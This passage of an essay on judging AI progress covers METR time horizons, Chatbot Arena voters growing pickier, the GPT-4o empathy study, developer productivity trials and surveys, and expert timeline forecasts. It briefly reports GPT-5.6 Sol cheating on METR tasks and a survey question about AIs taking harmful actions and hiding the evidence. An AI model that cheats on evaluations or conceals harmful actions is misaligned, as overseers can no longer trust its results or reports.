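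If he was right, models would keep setting records on selected benchmarks without another broad leap in usefulness. This was consistent with what Gary Marcus told him, that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of this diagnosis. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he agreed that pretraining seemed to be delivering weaker returns than before. He had thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He lowered his probability that AI would be able to automate AI research completely by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. But he saw no plateau, because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than before:

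| Period | Doubling time, according to Greenblatt | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to GPT-5 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |

Greenblatt warned that the figure for 2025 might reflect a single jump, the release of o3, followed by ordinary progress. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years.

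The same release looked like a plateau to others partly because of what they compared it with. Lovely argued in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 had seemed astonishing beside much older technology. OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each made GPT-5 less surprising. METR estimated that GPT-5's time horizon was 27 times as long as GPT-4's. If a 27-fold gain arrives in five equal steps, each step is slightly less than a doubling and doesn't seem revolutionary.

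The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so progress on this measure was, if anything, slightly faster. GPT-4's horizon was 33 times as long as GPT-3's, and Lovely thought the smaller multiple for GPT-5 suggested a relative slowdown. But the second interval was also shorter, at 29 months rather than 34.

Saturated benchmarks added to the impression of a plateau. When Lovely asked New Scientist's reporter which tests showed a smaller leap, the reporter named MMLU and a programming test called HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-3 had scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched the earlier gain of 67 points, because only 33 were left. On SWE-bench Verified, where much higher scores were still possible, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

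Later models settled the dispute about the rate, at least for software. Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days implied that the record time horizon would rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to just under five hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of METR's wide confidence interval was above that forecast. Cotra notes that, of the 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. In April Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, higher than it had been before GPT-5 disappointed him. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) similarly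 shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

The newest time horizons are less certain. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which it cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. But even 11.3 hours is about five times GPT-5's horizon from less than a year earlier.

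Newport was still right that gains had become more concentrated, though he mistakenly expected focused training to produce only incremental gains. Greenblatt found that models were doing best on large software tasks whose results a computer can easily check. He estimated that time horizons on such tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected them to be about four times as long. He also thought that models' judgement in less clear-cut situations was poor in many fields and improving much more slowly. People whose work depends mainly on judgement could reasonably have seen much less progress than programmers did.

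### Rising standards

The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that people judge a model against what they are used to, but it can't show this because the models, the users and their questions were all changing at the same time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) isolated the effect using votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Visitors can choose a winner, declare a tie or vote that "both are bad".

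Chen and colleagues kept only votes comparing two frozen models. Some of these models were dated versions that a company promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0613. The others had published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. If verdicts on the same pair changed over that time, the cause had to be the voters, their prompts or the way the website and companies ran the models.

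The study describes each vote with a simple model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*ₐ and *q*_b, and has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. Then

"both are bad" if max(*q*ₐ, *q*_b) < *r*

and otherwise the voter prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. A voter with a threshold of 5 chooses the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both answers, but still thinks the first is better. Rejections can also increase because voters look more closely and notice more faults, which lowers *q*, or because the answers really are worse. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either of the first two cases.

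Voters became harsher over time. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on the same pairs of models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024. The share rose for all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models barely moved in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points in the first months, when there were few votes and models, and then partly recovered. The evidence that relative judgements are stable therefore comes mainly from eight months of 2024.

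Chen and colleagues then tested other explanations by repeating the analysis on parts of the data where each should have had less effect:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjusting for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Companies ran the models differently | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
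| Changes to the website | Only periods between changes | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

The rise was smaller in some of these comparisons but never disappeared. People who joined later were also harsher from the start. With each later month of arrival, the chance that their first recorded vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points, so they seem to have formed their standards before they reached the site. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise through long experience rather than through contrast with the last model seen.

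Rising standards can hide a great deal of progress. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start of this period and 20.6% at the end. Someone who looked only at how often people found AI's answers unacceptable would have concluded that AI had not improved in those 15 months.

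Researchers can also use frozen models to correct for the change. Suppose voters reject a model's answers 15% of the time in January and 21% in June, while rejections of other frozen models rise by five points. Subtracting those five points leaves a rise of one point that might be specific to the model. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most data. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that did not include the model being corrected, the average fell to 0.19 points, and only three models still showed a significant rise.

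The correction works whatever the shared cause, so its success does not prove that the voters were responsible. If everyone's prompts had become harder, verdicts on all the frozen models would also have worsened together. Chen and colleagues could not read the prompts, so they relied on labels for language, subject and difficulty. Their calculations suggest that unrecorded features would have to matter far more than the recorded ones to explain the whole trend, but some of the trend may come from people asking for more as they learn what AI can do.

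Another limit is that the site identified voters by network address, which several people may share. People who choose to compare chatbots for fun may also not be typical. The data can't distinguish higher thresholds from closer scrutiny, or show that better models caused either one, because the models' average strength rose almost steadily over time.

Rising standards are a plausible reason for the reaction to GPT-5, but the study did not measure that reaction because its votes end in August 2024, before o3 or GPT-5. We also can't simply extend the trend, because a share can't keep rising by 1.71 points a month for long. At that rate, rejections of a fixed pair would have risen by another 48 points by December 2026.

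### Did GPT-4o's successors lose their empathy?

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Many described the model as warm and understanding, and its successors as cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this perceived difference in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies on six scales from 1 to 10.

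| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were too small to distinguish from chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice they should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A user who missed GPT-4o's warmth would have had little chance of noticing this improvement.

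The study does not show that the users imagined the change. Its judge was a product of the first author's company, and Keeman and Keeman had not checked its scores against human ratings. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so a ceiling in the scale may have hidden differences. Both successors they tested were small models, while many of the protesters may have been comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5.

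Human judges did notice a difference in tone. An evaluator for Surge AI, a company that sells human assessments of AI, found GPT-5's advice useful and logical but wrote that it "didn't really intuit the vulnerability and yearning implicit in the prompt". OpenAI also took the complaints seriously. TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* (2025) reports that the company had already restored GPT-4o once, the previous August, and promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Users were probably right that something had changed, even if "empathy" was not the best word. Their complaint was still poor evidence about overall progress, because a model can become less pleasant and more capable in the same update.

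### Complaints that are right

Sometimes a product really does get worse, because companies can change the model behind it without changing its name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that compared two versions of ChatGPT's model, released three months apart in 2023, and found that they handled several tasks differently. Even an unchanged model can give different answers if the company changes the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt or limits the length of replies.

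GPT-5 made such changes harder to detect, because ChatGPT now chose which version of the model would answer each question. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Something close to that happened on launch day. The next day, Willison (2025) quoted Altman's explanation that the switching system had been broken for much of launch day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". People who complained that day were right about the product they were using, but they would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI's best model had stopped improving, since many of them had probably not been using it.

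## How well do people judge what AI adds to their own work?

People who use AI at work often estimate how much time it saves them, and others treat these estimates as evidence of what AI can do. Researchers can check these estimates more directly than most impressions of AI, by timing people as they work with and without it. When METR did this with experienced programmers in 2025, the programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it was slowing them down.

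### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and logged their time. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive with AI just because the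 code was longer or one job was split into several.

Becker and colleagues also described the trial to outside experts and offered them money for accurate predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
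| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. The experts' mistake was understandable, since earlier experiments had found that AI sped people up on simpler, artificial tasks. The developers had just done the work themselves, yet their estimate was barely different from their forecast.

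The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns AI tools from the first half of 2025. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is more relevant today, and it is also more secure. The 95% confidence interval for the measured change ran from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown might have been very small. But even at +2%, the developers' belief would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

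*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. Plausible results range from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. This wide range is a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to programmers in general, but it doesn't change what the 16 people in the study believed about their own work.

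The developers were fairly good at judging time in other ways. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also said that AI helped less with work they knew well, and Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that the slowdown was larger on such tasks. They misjudged the overall effect of AI, which was harder to observe. A developer who finishes a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

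Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the mistake. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible on the screen. The total of many small delays is harder to notice than a page of code written in seconds. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it all.

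Developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and Becker and colleagues considered the evidence unclear. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. This may have been sensible if it made their work more pleasant, so continued use of an AI tool is weak evidence that it saves time.

Part of the gap might have come from developers doing more work with AI than they would have by hand. On tasks where AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected the task to take without it. If the extra code was useful, they might reasonably have compared their time with how long the fuller version would have taken by hand. But the difference was not statistically significant, longer code isn't necessarily better, and developers who reported expanding their tasks were slowed down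 less than the others.

### Why the follow-up gave no clean answer

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so even without other problems the trial could not have ruled out that AI made no difference.

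The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to join a trial in which they couldn't use AI for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

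For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so the average saving is 27.5%. If the developer withholds the three tasks AI helps with most, the trial finds a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. That assumes developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial partly supports this, because the developers were right that AI helped less with familiar work, even though they misjudged its average effect. METR also thinks the bias is limited, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing.

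Other problems made the figures harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept unwelcome conditions. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The time logs had also become less reliable, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task.

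METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this conclusion mainly on conversations with participants and described its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR had to interpret the trial using developers' impressions, which the trial was meant to replace with measurements.

### Giving everyone AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. They all worked on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

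Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so people who relied on it had no reason to avoid taking part. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, because METR chose the task. Since the pilot compared the time needed to reach the same result, participants couldn't seem faster by switching to easier work.

The 1.8 figure is the gain from one model to another, not the gain from AI as a whole. It also comes from a single task where anyone can measure success by timing the script, and AI may help less with work that is harder to check. METR calls the pilot an unpolished note with less review than its main research. If participants in later versions also guess their own speed-up, the results could show whether people still misjudge it as badly as they did in early 2025.

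*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes another way to measure AI's total contribution without asking anyone to give it up. Researchers would estimate how long a set of tasks takes a person without AI, then pay people to do them with the latest AI tools. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in valuable fields. The weak point is the estimate of the time without AI. If researchers think a task takes 80 hours without AI and it takes 40, they will overstate the speed-up by a factor of two.

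Reusing the same tasks would at least make results easier to compare across models. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries among the emerging solutions, based on interviews with 16 people who run trials of this kind.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a person who judges time perfectly can give a misleading answer about what AI adds, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and changing a program. At first, each document and each change takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each per day. AI then halves the time for a program change but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly between the two, and now finishes four documents and eight changes.

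The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes the engineer 1.33 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the engineer 1.5 times as fast. Both figures are correct, but neither is the increase in value. To calculate that, METR supposes that the value of a day's work is

value = √(documents × changes)

so that extra changes are worth less if the number of documents stays the same. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or by a factor of 1.41. METR's second example has a larger gap, because a program change that used to take five hours takes one hour with AI:

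| Measure of the gain | Changes twice as fast | Changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the tasks people did before AI | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 times | 2.24 times |
| Speed on the tasks people do now | 1.50 times | 3.00 times |

The order of the three measures holds if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work to produce the most value. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that people know how much AI helps, so the order could sometimes be different in practice.

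The gap between speed and value can be much wider when AI greatly speeds up a minor task. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the academic's overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times. The academic could honestly report working almost four times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

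### What 349 technical workers reported

In May 2026, METR published *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, a survey of 349 people, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. It asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One would expect this gap if people spent some of the time they saved on less important work, and METR was surprised that it wasn't larger.

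Even the lower figures may be too high. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other asked about the fraction of the value. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should have put the fraction at about a half. But the answers differed noticeably, so the wording of the question affected how large the gain seemed.

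METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth. But they might have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their work.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because they described AI doing things that seemed beyond its abilities. A fifth did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than in value. The last two had not given enough information to judge. METR therefore could not confirm any of the seven claims, though its checks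 were informal. Because METR picked out the most extreme answers, the checks reveal little about the accuracy of a typical respondent who reported a twofold gain.

Looking back, the survey's median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial. The developers in that trial believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The survey's figure is close to what the developers believed and far from what METR measured. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right, but their agreement with the developers' beliefs doesn't show that they were.

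Another limitation is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply.

### From more code to more software

A developer can be right that AI helps them produce more and still overestimate how much this adds to their company's output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this using records of about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes in output at firms that had adopted it with those at firms that had not yet. For example, if output rose by 10% at adopters and 4% at the others, they would attribute the difference of six percentage points to AI.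 This works only if output would have changed similarly in both groups without AI.

After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes for colleagues to review. But the number of tasks and larger projects that firms completed did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a gain of more than 12%. They also found no evidence that firms were completing bigger tasks, which would have hidden a gain.

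Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviewers took longer and left more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Developers who wrote code faster would have noticed the gain immediately, but some of the extra work fell on the colleagues who had to check their code. Asking only developers how much AI helps them can miss that extra work.

The results do not rule out a gain of several per cent from AI at these firms, and counting completed tasks misses improvements in quality. The results also average over everyone at a firm, including people who did not use the new tools, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

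How much faster coding helps depends on the rest of the job. After Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, METR (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate what this meant for a researcher's total output. If β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster the coding has become, the overall gain is

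*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ measures how easily additional code can make up for a shortage of other work. Take a researcher who used to spend 40% of the time coding and now codes eight times as fast. If code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 2), output rises 3.8 times. If it is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), output rises only about 1.8 times, even though the increase in coding speed is the same. Review at Chen and Stratton's firms is an example of poor substitution, because writing more code does not get the existing code checked.

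### What self-reports can still show

A report of a modest time saving is weak evidence that AI saved any time, because developers in the 2025 trial sincerely reported saving 20% of their time when they had in fact slowed down. But it would be a mistake to correct every claim made in 2026 by subtracting 40 percentage points. The trial had only 16 developers and used tools that are now old, and METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with an experiment using the same people and the same measure.

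Reports about particular tasks can be stronger evidence. A person who gets a working program in an afternoon, when similar programs used to take weeks, is unlikely to be wrong that AI sped up the work. They could still misjudge how much time it saved or whether the program was worth having.

METR argues for keeping surveys because they are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. Trials that take AI away from some participants are expensive, and will become more so as the gap between working with and without AI grows. Outsiders also need evidence on how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies. Surveys are easy to run there, and METR ran one for its assessment of Anthropic. Surveys can also cover topics that a trial of working speed does not measure. METR's survey included questions about which AI abilities had impressed people most, how they reviewed AI's work, and whether an AI had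 taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence.

Repeated surveys could also show whether AI's contribution is growing, even if people exaggerate it. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, an increase of about 54%. If people exaggerated both figures by the same factor, the increase would still be right. However, respondents gave both figures in 2026, so the earlier one depends on memory, and people's standards for AI can rise over time. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid relying on memory and test their forecast of a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027.

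To get better answers, METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and giving priority to managers or people who study productivity over the workers themselves. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but some named a sum larger than METR's estimate of their whole wage. To give the answers real consequences, METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people have a reason to think carefully about what it is worth to them.

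## Have expert judgements of overall progress proved right?

Researchers with decades in a field should be able to judge AI progress better than most users. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson described returning to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a branch of the field he had worked in two decades earlier. He guessed that the branch had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in those twenty years. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed and had not noticed any acceleration.

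By 2017 Hanson had put the question to about 15 experts, most of whom answered for their own subfield. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level before the twenty years began. *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, lists most of the answers at 10% or less.

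Hanson asked experts about what they had seen for themselves, so they didn't have to guess at future breakthroughs. He also asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. A survey of fields defined today would contain too many successes, because anyone can look back, pick out an area that did well and call it a field.

### From a percentage to a date

A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years would need another 380 years to cover the rest at the same pace. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

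The answer changes completely if the pace doubles every five years from then on. The distance covered after *T* years is

0.25 × (5 / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/5) − 1)

and this reaches 95 points after about 29 years. For a long time the two futures would be hard to tell apart. After ten years, the steady field would have gained 2.5 points and the accelerating one 5.4. The accelerating field would then cover about half of the whole distance in its last five years.

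Hanson's later respondents gave some reason to doubt that progress was steady. Nine of the respondents said whether progress was accelerating. The three who reported no change all answered in 2012. Four later respondents had noticed acceleration, and three of them, who answered in 2015 or 2016, placed it in the previous five years or less. Two others thought progress had slowed.

Critics of the method also asked how much computing power a steady pace would require. In the two decades before the survey, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If every 5% of progress needs another thousandfold increase, 372 more years at that pace would need about 10⁵⁶ times as much. A more careful estimate, based on falling hardware prices and economic growth, gives 10⁵³. Either figure implies far more computation than evolution needed to produce human beings, so the critics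 concluded that the last 90% of the distance must take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

Savings that grow by 10% a year behave in the same way. They take about 217 years to get from $1 to $1 billion, a tenth of the way to $10 billion, and only 24 more to cover the rest. After 217 years, a saver would be right to report being 10% of the way there, but badly wrong to expect the total to be 2,170 years.

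One possible reply is that computing power isn't what limits AI progress, because nobody would know what to run on an unlimited computer. Hanson could not easily make this reply, since he had suggested elsewhere that better hardware drives much of the improvement in algorithms.

About ten years after the first answers, one critic checked them against what had happened since. At a steady pace, analogical reasoning should have gained about 2.5 points in that time. The critic gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of a kind Mitchell had studied, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. The model got nine right. In language, where Cardie's estimate implied another ten points, the critic struggled to name a task at which models were still worse than people. Other answers were hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of progress in "knowledge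 representation" and progress in robotic grasping was unclear.

Ten letter puzzles test only a small part of analogical reasoning, but the result is hard to reconcile with a gain of 2.5 points, so it counts against the extrapolation. Mitchell could still have been right about 1992 to 2012, and nobody can show that she was wrong, because "distance to human level" has no agreed unit.

### Newcomers and veterans

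AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016. Respondents said how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates their answers and those of Hanson's respondents at a constant pace. The answers from Hanson's respondents imply a median of 372 years from 2020, because an expert who said 5% in 2012 implied 380 more years, and eight of those had passed by 2020. The 2016 answers imply only 36 years from 2020, or 2056.

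Experience accounts for much of the difference:

| Time in the subfield | Respondents in 2016 | Median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The 142-year figure rests on eight people, so it could easily have been very different. But veterans have good reason to give longer estimates, even if everyone describes the past correctly. Suppose a field advances by 0.25 points a year for 15 years and then by 2 points a year for five. A researcher who has been there for all 20 has seen 13.75 points of progress, an average of about 0.7 a year, and extrapolates to another 125 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen only the fast period and extrapolates to another 43.

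Which of them is closer to the truth depends on whether the fast period lasts, and they can't tell that from their experience. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield had accelerated. AI Impacts also considers the possibility that newcomers overrate what they have seen.

The two surveys also covered different subjects. Hanson's included areas, such as knowledge representation, that nobody in the 2016 sample named. Even among machine learning researchers, answers from people who gave their subfield as machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years for human-level performance, compared with 44 years for people who named a narrower subfield. One would expect the reverse, because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

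More recent studies also find that the answer depends on who is asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased models, and they may also have absorbed their employers' optimism. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

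### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers and found a combined date of about 2058. It also reports a similar survey of 296 researchers in 2019, which gave 2060. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060 too, but its October 2023 survey gave 2047.

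It is too early to know whether 2047 is right, but a 13-year change in 14 months suggests that at least one of the last two answers was far off. Part of the change could come from a different mix of respondents, because AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six.

Asking the same people again avoids that problem. Zhang and colleagues did this with 49 respondents from 2016, and their combined date for human-level AI had moved in the other direction, from 2062 to 2076, although in such a small group the change could be due to chance. Over the same period, researchers as a whole brought forward their date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller from 2059 to 2034. They could therefore see language models improving and still leave their date for human-level AI almost unchanged.

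AI has now reached some of the nearer milestones. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists two from mathematics in the 2023 survey. Researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, but it produced one of that standard, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, less than three years later. They expected it to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026.

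Events should arrive before the median date half the time, so an early arrival does not in itself show that a forecast was bad. But an arrival in three years when the median was 27 is a much larger miss. Nor had the forecasts been getting more accurate. When AI Impacts repeated the survey with more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median for the Millennium-type problem was about 2054, four years later than the 2023 answers had implied.

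AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys against common criticisms. In 2023 the project wrote to around 20,000 researchers, paid them to take part and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded, compared with 4% in a similar survey by another team, and nearly everyone who began the survey finished it. The sampling was therefore fairly good, but a representative sample of researchers can still be wrong about the future. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and argues that policymakers who ignore them will have to rely on their own guesses.

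### Dates that depend on the wording

In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two questions look nearly equivalent, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The answers were decades apart:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
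|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

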